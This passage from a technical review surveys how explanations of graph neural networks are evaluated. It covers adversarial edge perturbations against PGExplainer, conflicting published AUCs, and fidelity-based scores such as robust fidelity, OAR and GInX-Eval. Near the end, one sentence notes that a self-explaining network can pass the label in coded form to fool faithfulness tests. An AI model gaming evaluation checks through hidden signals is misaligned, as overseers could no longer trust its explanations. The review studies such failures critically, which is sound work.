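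Random noise may also miss the changes that matter most. Li, Geisler and colleagues (*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, 2025) looked for a few edge changes that would mislead PGExplainer without changing the classifier's label. They chose PGExplainer partly because an earlier comparison had found its explanations the most stable. The tasks were node classification on graphs from the ShapeGGen generator. The table shows results for one dataset of about 300 nodes with planted houses. Accuracy is the Jaccard index with the ground truth, and cosine similarity compares the edge masks before and after the change.

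| Change to the graph | Edges changed | Labels changed | Accuracy afterwards | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.641 | – |
| Chosen to mislead the explainer | 5.6 | 0.2% | 0.375 | 0.975 |
| Random, anywhere in the graph | 15 | 1.1% | 0.638 | 0.945 |
| Random, near the explained node | 16 | 19.9% | 0.045 | 0.941 |

Fewer than six well-chosen changes reduced PGExplainer's accuracy by two fifths. The same changes also lowered GNNExplainer's accuracy from 0.711 to 0.397 in a single run.

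Li and colleagues treat random changes near the node as a failed attack because the changes alter a fifth of the labels. But the other four fifths of the nodes kept their labels, and their average accuracy can't have been above 0.06, or the overall average would exceed 0.045. So where the changes fall may matter more than how cleverly they are chosen. Fifteen random changes across a graph of this size will mostly land far from the node.

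The table probably overstates the damage to the explanations, because the study scores every explanation against the ground truth for the original graph. If a change deletes an edge of the house, that edge still counts as correct, and even a perfect explainer would lose accuracy. The chosen changes also moved the predicted probability by 0.14 on average, so the classifier's output changed even though the label stayed the same.

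Cosine similarity was almost useless here, since it was 0.945 when accuracy hardly moved and 0.941 when accuracy collapsed. Like rank correlation, it is computed over all the edges, most of which were never in the explanation.

### Stable effects, and different subgraphs from the same scores

*On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) measures stability using the classifier's output. Its graphs represent computer programs, with blocks of instructions as nodes and the possible jumps between them as edges. A three-layer GCN classified the programs as malicious or benign with 94.7% accuracy.

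One study made ten copies of each program with a few random nodes removed and ten with a few random edges removed. It kept only the copies to which the classifier gave the same label as the original and a similar vector for the whole graph. It then explained each remaining copy and computed the explanation's fidelity, which measures how the classifier's output changes when the explanation is removed or when only the explanation is kept. The consistency score is the gap between the highest and lowest fidelity.

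The gaps were generally narrow when the explanation was removed and somewhat wider when it was kept alone. This helps an analyst who mainly wants explanations of steady quality, but the explainers may still have returned different parts of the program. In the graph with two identical houses, for example, an explainer could switch from one house to the other between copies without changing its fidelity.

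The study also shows that the same edge scores can give different subgraphs, depending on the rule for selecting edges. The usual rule keeps the k highest-scored edges, which may be scattered across the graph. The alternative starts from the highest-scored edge and repeatedly adds the highest-scored edge that touches the subgraph built so far. With this rule, the classifier's accuracy nearly doubled on GNNExplainer's subgraphs with less than 90% of the edges. One likely reason is that the classifier had trained on connected graphs.

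### Stable and wrong

These measures don't test whether an explanation is right. On a large citation network, Agarwal and colleagues found that GraphMask was by far the most stable of nine methods, with an instability of 0.125, while most of the others scored between 0.36 and 0.38. But it was also the least faithful, with an unfaithfulness of 0.586, compared with 0.431 for random edges. Unfaithfulness is the average difference between the classifier's output on the full input and its output on the explanation.

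A small spread between seeds can also mislead, because an explainer can make the same mistake with every seed. In *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks*, PGExplainer consistently ranked the base graph above the motif.

Unstable explanations can also be correct, as in the graph with two houses. Low stability is therefore a reason to check whether several correct explanations exist before attributing it to a fault in the explainer.

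### Replicating PGExplainer

In 2021, Holdijk and colleagues published a replication of Luo and colleagues' PGExplainer paper. They found that the paper and its code disagreed in places, so someone who reimplements PGExplainer from the paper alone may end up with a slightly different method. PGExplainer still outperformed GNNExplainer in the replication, but Holdijk and colleagues had doubts about how the original study evaluated explanations. Luo and colleagues did not share those doubts.

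They also found that batch normalisation ran in training mode during evaluation. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In training mode, it calculates both from the current batch. In evaluation mode, it uses fixed values stored during training, so an input gets the same output whatever else is in the batch.

This matters particularly for soft masks. Suppose a layer produces the values 4, 6 and 8, and the stored mean and standard deviation match those of the values. Training and evaluation modes both normalize them to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a soft mask then halves every message, the values become 2, 3 and 4. Training mode still gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as if there were no mask, while evaluation mode gives −2.45, −1.84 and −1.22.

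Training mode can therefore hide some of the distribution shift that makes soft masks unreliable, so the explainers may look better than they would on a correctly configured classifier. It is unclear how much this affects the published scores, because a real mask does not shrink all messages equally.

The replication also used different GCN models from the original, according to a note in Lustrewilkin's *PGExplainer*, a copy of the original code repository. A lower AUC in later work that builds on the replication could therefore come from the classifier, the corrected evaluation or both.

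### Conflicting scores on BA-2motifs

Researchers have scored the same explainers on BA-2motifs many times. The table compares some of the published AUCs.

| Study | Scores for | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2020 | Edges | 0.742 | 0.926 | – |
| Luo, Zhao and colleagues, longer version | Edges | 0.498 | 0.566 | – |
| Miao and colleagues | Edges | 0.674 | 0.846 | 0.987 |
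| Chen, Ni and colleagues | Edges | 0.515 | 0.672 | – |
| Rong and colleagues | Nodes | 0.487 | 0.268 | – |
| Groß and colleagues | Nodes | 0.82 | – | 0.80 |

PGExplainer's AUC ranges from 0.268 to 0.926. *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the lowest value, and it scored nodes instead of edges. Each node received the average score of its edges, and the AUC was computed against the motif's nodes.

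In the running example, this conversion can lower the AUC substantially. Suppose every house edge scores 0.6, every tree edge scores 0.5, and the edge that joins the house to the tree scores 0. The edge AUC is 1. But node e touches two house edges and the joining edge, so its average is 0.4, below nearly all the tree nodes, and the node AUC is about 0.81.

If the edge ranking is perfect, the node AUC is at least 0.80, because the other four house nodes touch only house edges and therefore outrank every tree node. Averaging alone is therefore unlikely to turn 0.926 into 0.268.

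The classifier is a more likely cause of much of the gap. Rong and colleagues used the trained networks and PGExplainer code from the replication by Holdijk and colleagues. Luo and Zhao's longer version also used code from an independent replication, with a standard GCN, and its AUC for edges was already down to 0.566, which accounts for 0.36 of the total drop of 0.66. The remaining 0.30 coincides with the change from edges to nodes, but the two studies probably also differ in other ways, such as the random seed and the training of the explainer.

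The network in the 2023 study classified every test graph correctly, and the paper's own method, LARA, scored 0.913 on it. LARA learns how the output changes when groups of nodes are removed, so its high score suggests that the network responds to the house motif. PGExplainer's low score is therefore more likely to come from a reversed ranking than from a classifier that ignores the motif.

The same study's results for node classification differ. On BA-Shapes, all four methods scored between 0.447 and 0.517, including GNNExplainer, whose original edge AUC was 0.925. On Tree-Cycles, all four scored between 0.611 and 0.641. When such different methods get nearly the same score, and that score is far from earlier results, the cause is probably something they share, such as the classifier or the choice of which nodes count as positives and negatives.

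GSAT's fall from 0.987 to 0.80 has at least two possible causes. Groß and colleagues scored nodes, and they retrained GSAT with their own network settings. Scoring nodes could account for most of the drop if they averaged edge scores as in the example above, but other ways of converting edge scores to node scores would have different effects.

GNNExplainer's score moved in the opposite direction, and its AUC of 0.82 in the same study is higher than any of its edge scores in the table. Scoring nodes instead of edges can also raise an AUC, as it does when an explainer misses only the edge between b and c, so this change could have contributed to both shifts. With these shifts, GSAT leads GNNExplainer by 0.31 in one study and trails it by 0.02 in the other.

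Comparing explainers within a study is more reliable than comparing them between studies, but still not entirely reliable. PGExplainer's ROC AUC is 0.07 to 0.18 higher than GNNExplainer's in all four studies that score edges, but 0.22 lower in the one study that scores nodes.

GNNExplainer's scores of 0.487, 0.498 and 0.515 are all close to chance, so they conflict less than they appear to. Differences of a few points between papers may just be noise, given the spread of about 0.11 between seeds in the study by Chen, Ni and colleagues.

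Most of these gaps would be easy to trace to a cause. A researcher who has saved an explainer's edge scores can use them to compute both the edge AUC and the node AUC, and any difference must come from whether edges or nodes are scored. Changing the classifier while keeping the scoring code fixed would isolate the classifier's effect.

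## Scoring a subgraph by its effect on the classifier

Scoring an explanation by AUC against a motif requires a ground-truth subgraph, which most real datasets lack and which the classifier may not use. Fidelity scores avoid both problems by testing the classifier itself. The evaluator removes the explanation from the graph, or keeps only the explanation, and runs the classifier again.

### Fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus

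Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) define two scores in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. P(y | G) is the probability that the classifier gives label y for graph G.

- Fidelity-plus is P(y | G) − P(y | G without the explanation). A high value means that the explanation is necessary.
- Fidelity-minus is P(y | G) − P(y | the explanation alone). A value near zero means that the explanation is sufficient.

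Other papers use the names differently. Proszewska and Siddharth call fidelity-plus "sufficiency", while *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) computes fidelity-plus by emptying the graph and adding the highest-scored parts back. Papers also differ in how they treat the sign. Suppose a classifier gives a graph a 70% chance of being a house, and the six house edges alone a 98% chance. Fidelity-minus is then −0.28, which looks better than the perfect score of 0. *GInX-Eval* takes absolute values, so the same explanation would get 0.28 and look flawed.

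Some scores use the classifier's predicted labels instead of its probabilities. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of sufficiency as the share of graphs that keep their prediction when only the explanation remains, and the probability of necessity as the share whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed.

The table applies the first two definitions to the 26-edge house graph, using the roof formula as the classifier. P(house) is 0.98 if the roof triangle is complete and 0.02 if not.

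| Explanation | Edges | Fidelity-plus | Fidelity-minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof triangle | 3 | 0.96 | 0 |
| House | 6 | 0.96 | 0 |
| House and eight tree edges | 14 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Whole graph | 26 | 0.96 | 0 |
| One roof edge | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Six tree edges | 6 | 0 | 0.96 |

The six tree edges score poorly, as they should, and fidelity-minus shows that one roof edge isn't enough. But the first four explanations tie, even though one of them is the whole graph.

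### Larger explanations score too well

The whole graph always has a fidelity-minus of zero, because keeping all of it changes nothing. It often has a high fidelity-plus too, because removing everything leaves no evidence for the label. Combining the two scores doesn't prevent the whole graph from scoring well. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a characterisation score, the harmonic mean of fidelity-plus and one minus fidelity-minus. This score is 0.98 for each of the first four explanations and 0.07 for the single roof edge.

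Many papers report sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out, alongside fidelity. Proszewska and Siddharth exclude sparsity from their framework because an explanation can score higher by omitting something important. Comparing explainers at a fixed explanation size avoids that problem but requires choosing the size.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that fidelity-plus does not depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains, because removing the whole explanation removes the relevant edges regardless of what else it includes. Deleting each explanation edge with a fixed probability has the same flaw. At a probability of 0.3, at least one roof edge is deleted in 66% of draws for each of the first four explanations.

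Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges, chosen at random from the explanation. With three deletions, the average drop in P(house) is 0.96 for the triangle, 0.92 for the house, 0.53 for the fourteen-edge explanation and 0.31 for the whole graph. Surplus edges lower the score because some of the deletions fall on them. The number of deletions has to be the same for every graph in the dataset, because surplus edges would no longer lower the score if it grew with the explanation.

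The researchers tested this on GSAT's explanations for a dataset of planted motifs. When they kept the top 90% of each graph's edges instead of the top 30%, a score with a fixed deletion probability barely changed, going from 18 to 21 out of 100, while the new score fell from 54 to 34. The new score corrects only the necessity side, since the whole graph is still perfectly sufficient.

### Graphs unlike the training data

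Distribution shift is the more serious objection, and it affects these scores as well as the explainers. Zheng and colleagues point out that a classifier can be accurate on typical graphs but not on a lone NO₂ group or a molecule with part of it removed. The output may therefore change a lot only because the remaining graph is unlike those the classifier was trained on.

A bad explanation can also look good because its subgraph is unusual. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, Fang, Liu and colleagues describe a molecule that is mutagenic because of an NH₂ group. When their classifier received only a harmless carbon–chlorine pair from that molecule, it still predicted "mutagenic". The pair would therefore score well on fidelity-minus as an explanation.

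*GInX-Eval* reports similar problems across six datasets. On the handwritten digits, the mask with the best fidelity-minus was the exact inverse of the ground truth. On BA-2motifs, random edge weights scored best. These masks may have scored well partly because they keep so much of the graph. The ground truth covers 23.5% of the edges in the digit graphs, so its inverse keeps about three quarters of them, and random weights leave almost every edge partly in place.

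A more direct test used graphs with one of two motifs, a house or a grid, attached to a base graph. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the edges outside the motif first, although this should not hurt a classifier that relies on the motif. After they trained the network further on the reduced graphs, removing these edges no longer lowered accuracy. This suggests that the original network had made errors because the reduced graphs were unlike those it was trained on.

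The original drop may also have been a correct measurement of what the network was using. The edge counter from the earlier examples would fail too when tree edges disappear, and further training could teach it to recognise the house instead. A deployed classifier's sensitivity to a missing tree edge is real behaviour, whether or not it should be called a reason for the prediction.

### Removing only a few edges

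Zheng and colleagues' remedy, robust fidelity, keeps the altered graphs close to the original. For fidelity-plus, it deletes each explanation edge with probability α₁ instead of deleting them all. For fidelity-minus, it keeps the whole explanation and keeps each remaining edge with probability α₂. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the usual scores. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the graph doesn't change, so every explanation scores zero.

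The experiments used α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and averaged the scores over 50 random draws. In the running example, the robust fidelity-plus of the house is 0.26, because at least one roof edge disappears in 27% of draws. The score of the six tree edges is still 0. The gap between the two scores is smaller than before, but each draw removes less than one edge on average.

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues damaged the ground-truth subgraphs by deleting between 0 and 90% of the motif's edges and adding between 0 and 90% of the other edges. For each level of added edges, they measured the rank correlation between a fidelity score and the edit distance, the number of edge changes separating the damaged subgraph from the true one. The ideal correlation is −1 for fidelity-plus and 1 for fidelity-minus.

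| Network and dataset | Fidelity-plus | Robust version | Fidelity-minus | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

The improvement for the GCN on MUTAG is large. On Tree-Grid, a node classification task, both versions ranked the explanations for GIN almost exactly backwards, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the network's poor generalisation.

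The test is easier to pass than it looks. It holds the number of added edges constant within each correlation, which hides the preference for large explanations that the paper acknowledges its method does not fix. It also judges explanations by their closeness to the motif, so it can validate a fidelity score only where the classifier uses the motif. Deleting motif edges from a mask lowers its AUC by definition, yet the paper counts AUC's correlation of −1.000 in every row as support for AUC.

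In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) later identified two remaining weaknesses. Some classifiers respond badly even to small deletions, and a fixed share of a large explanation is still a lot of edges. Their new version first trains the classifier further on inputs with up to a share β randomly removed, then never removes more than that share during scoring. With β = 0.1, it would remove at most two edges from the 26-edge graph, even if the explanation had fourteen edges and half of them were meant to be removed.

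In tests on images, time series and text, but not graphs, this version was better than earlier scores at ranking explainers that the researchers had deliberately degraded. Because of the further training, the score describes an adjusted copy of the classifier, which may rely on slightly different features from the original.

### Weighting altered graphs by how typical they are

Fang and colleagues keep the explanation fixed and randomly add and delete edges elsewhere, much as RDT-fidelity randomises the features outside a selection. Their score, OAR, then gives less weight to the strange results:

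1. An auto-encoder learns to rebuild graphs from the dataset.
2. The evaluator generates many altered graphs that all contain the explanation.
3. The classifier predicts a label for each of them, and the auto-encoder tries to rebuild each one.
4. The score is the weighted average of the predictions, where graphs that the auto-encoder rebuilds badly count for less. The closer this average is to the original prediction, the better the explanation.

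The weighting favors molecular graphs whose carbon rings are intact over those with broken rings. SimOAR, a version that needs less computation, drops the auto-encoder and limits the number of changed edges, on the grounds that graphs with few changes tend to be typical.

Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers by each score and compared each ranking with one based on recall of the ground truth. They call the measure of agreement Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, but the figures match the share of explainer pairs that both rankings put in the same order, so a random ranking would average 0.5 rather than 0.

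| Dataset | Plain removal | Generated background | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (planted motifs) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 (planted motifs) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenic molecules | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On the digits, plain removal and a method that fills in the background with a generative model both did worse than chance. A generative model can add evidence of its own. In the mutagenicity data, for example, chlorine often occurs with NH₂, so a generator given a chlorine group tends to add NH₂, and the classifier then predicts "mutagenic" because of the added NH₂ rather than the chlorine.

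OAR's advantage is large and appears on all four datasets, although each figure is computed from only 15 pairs of explainers. The score measures only sufficiency, so the whole graph again gets a perfect score.

### Retraining on what is left

*GInX-Eval* removes the 10% of each graph's edges that an explainer ranks highest. It trains the existing network further on the reduced training graphs, so that such graphs are no longer outside its training distribution, and then measures the error on reduced test graphs. It repeats this for the top 20%, 30% and so on. If the error rises sharply, the removed edges carried information that the network could not get from the rest of the graph.

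A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to early increases in error. An increase of 0.5 within the first 10% of edges adds 0.5 to the score, while the same increase between 80% and 90% adds only 0.1. An explainer therefore scores well if it puts the most informative edges first.

At a removal level close to the size of the ground truth, gradient methods and Occlusion, which removes parts of the graph one at a time, had the lowest scores on every dataset except Benzene. GNNExplainer, GSAT and PGMExplainer were competitive with both the ground truth and random edges. PGExplainer's result is unclear because the paper lists it among the methods no better than random but later says it performs well.

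Scoring no better than random is weaker evidence against an explainer here than it seems, because on every dataset except Benzene, removing random edges hurt the network's performance about as much as removing the ground truth did. In the running example, deleting eight of the 26 edges at random leaves the house intact only 8% of the time, so a random explainer also destroys most of the motifs. With real molecules, the problem is that random removal does too little damage. On MUTAG, the network still reached 85% accuracy after half the edges were removed at random, which leaves little room to tell explainers apart.

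The pattern of deletions can also reveal the label. If the evaluator disconnects an NO₂ group but leaves its atoms in place, the retrained network can learn that isolated oxygen atoms mean "mutagenic". Accuracy then stays high, and the NO₂ bonds look unimportant. The results in *GInX-Eval* fit this concern. Accuracy typically dropped by around 0.01 when the researchers set the weights of removed edges to zero but kept the nodes. It dropped by around 0.1 when they deleted the edges and any nodes left without edges, which is the method they used for their main results. The random masks in F-Fidelity address the same leak, because they don't depend on any explainer.

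### Faithfulness scores are not interchangeable

According to Azzolin and colleagues, all these scores are computed by altering part of the graph and averaging the change in the output. The scores differ in which alterations they allow and how they measure the change. The paper proves that using a different kind of alteration can change a subgraph's score by as much as the scale permits.

The edge counter provides a simple case. Suppose the explanation is the house.

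- If the evaluator deletes everything else, too few edges remain and the label becomes "ring". The explanation fails completely.
- If the evaluator replaces the tree with the background of another graph, the number of edges stays the same, since every background in this dataset has 20. The label never changes, and the explanation is perfectly sufficient.

Azzolin and colleagues found milder disagreements in practice. They compared three self-explaining networks on a dataset of planted motifs. When they swapped backgrounds and deleted random edges, explanations from the network LECI scored 81 out of 100 for sufficiency and those from GSAT scored 78. When they only deleted a fixed number of background edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are within a few points of the variation between seeds. On test graphs from a different distribution, the same switch had a clearer effect on LECI,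 whose score rose from 83 to 88 and overtook that of the third network, CIGA. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the paper also reports how the graphs were altered. Azzolin and colleagues add that a bank could choose the alterations that make its explanations look most faithful.

Another theorem concerns injective GNNs, which can give different outputs to any two graphs they can distinguish. In such a network, deleting any edge can shift the output slightly. If a strictly faithful explanation must contain everything that affects the output, it has to be the entire graph, whatever the network has learned. The practical solution is to ignore changes below some threshold, but the result then depends on the threshold.

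### Frameworks from 2026

Proszewska and Siddharth address another limit of fidelity, which is that probabilities from two classifiers are hard to compare because one network may be far more confident than the other. Their framework, AIM, turns every explanation into a hard subgraph and applies ten measures. Two compare explanations with ground truth where it exists. Five test explanations of single graphs for sufficiency, necessity, consistency and robustness to changed nodes or edges. The other three evaluate the general patterns that a network has learned. Of the 19 earlier papers they reviewed, 16 measured sufficiency and only two of those allowed for distribution shift, although the list omits OAR and *GInX-Eval*.

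In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) use no ground truth. They delete edges in the explainer's order until the prediction changes, up to 100 edges. The number of deletions is the explanation's effective compactness. Pertinence is the share of steps at which this order lowers the output further than a random order does. They also run each explainer repeatedly on the same input to measure its stability.

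Nerini and colleagues tested node and edge tasks but not graph classification. Across the four kinds of task, Integrated Gradients had an edge pertinence between 0.84 and 1.00, while GNNExplainer scored between 0.48 and 0.60. They treat 0.5 as the random level, so GNNExplainer's edge rankings would be little better than random. By contrast, GNNExplainer did well in *GInX-Eval*, which retrained the network and used graph classification.

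However, a random ranking can average less than 0.5 because ties count against the explainer. With the roof formula, the output stays at 0.98 until the first roof edge is removed, so most steps are ties. A random ranking would average only about 0.20, and even a perfect one would score 0.88. A pertinence of 0.54 could therefore be well above chance for some classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that ties can push scores below 0.5 and leave correcting this to later work.

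*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* tests whether an explanation improves a new network's accuracy on unfamiliar data. It divides each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight and trains networks on one part. An ordinary network learns from the labels alone, while a guided network is also penalized for sensitivity to nodes that the explainer marks as irrelevant. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage by which guidance improves accuracy on the other parts.

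The study trained 11,200 networks. With ground-truth explanations and GAT as the network, all 32 scores in the main table were positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. On MUTAG, most explainers helped, but less than the ground truth did. On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because the method first looks for the most common small pattern in an explainer's output, and this was often a path of three nodes. Such a path matches almost everywhere, so no nodes counted as irrelevant and guidance had no effect.

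Each score is also the best of three results, one for each of the other parts. If guidance made no difference and each result were equally likely to rise or fall, the best of three would be positive about 88% of the time. All 32 scores would be unlikely to be positive by chance, but a single positive score is weak evidence.

A good score with this method suggests that the explanation identifies the real cause of the label, which may not be what the original classifier used. The method therefore doesn't measure faithfulness. If a classifier relies on a shortcut and the explainer correctly identifies it, guiding a new network towards that shortcut should lower the new network's accuracy on unfamiliar data.

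### Do these scores agree with overlap?

The case that such scores agree with the ground truth began with CF². Tan, Geng and colleagues found that the harmonic mean of the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency was positively rank-correlated with F1 against the ground truth. If that held generally, researchers could rank explainers on real data without ground-truth explanations. Robust fidelity and OAR later matched the ground-truth rankings even more closely on the datasets their designers tested.

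Later results for plain fidelity conflict with this. It ranked explainers worse than chance on the digits in Fang and colleagues' experiments, and its correlation with edit distance had the wrong sign in several of Zheng and colleagues' tests. In *GInX-Eval*, the ground truth had a faithfulness of only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, on every dataset except Benzene. CF²'s correlation is therefore evidence about the explainers and datasets in that study and does not justify replacing ground truth with fidelity in general.

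Overlap and fidelity should differ whenever the classifier ignores part of the motif, so perfect agreement between them would not be desirable either. The table compares them on the 26-edge house graph, with every explanation treated as a hard mask.

| Classifier | Explanation | AUC | Label survives on the explanation alone | Removal changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof formula | Roof triangle | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
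| Roof formula | Whole graph | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Edge counter | House | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| Roof formula | Six tree edges | 0.35 | No | No |

AUC shows that the whole graph is useless as an explanation, which fidelity can't do. Fidelity shows that the triangle is a complete explanation and that the edge counter does not work from the house alone. Both measures give the six tree edges a poor score. Both can also be fooled by a self-explaining network whose extractor passes the label to its classifier in coded form, since such a network can learn to display the motif and can also pass some faithfulness tests.

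Robust fidelity can also help researchers check whether the classifier uses the ground-truth subgraph. If that subgraph scores badly on plain fidelity but well when only a few edges are removed, the bad score was probably due to the altered graphs being unusual.
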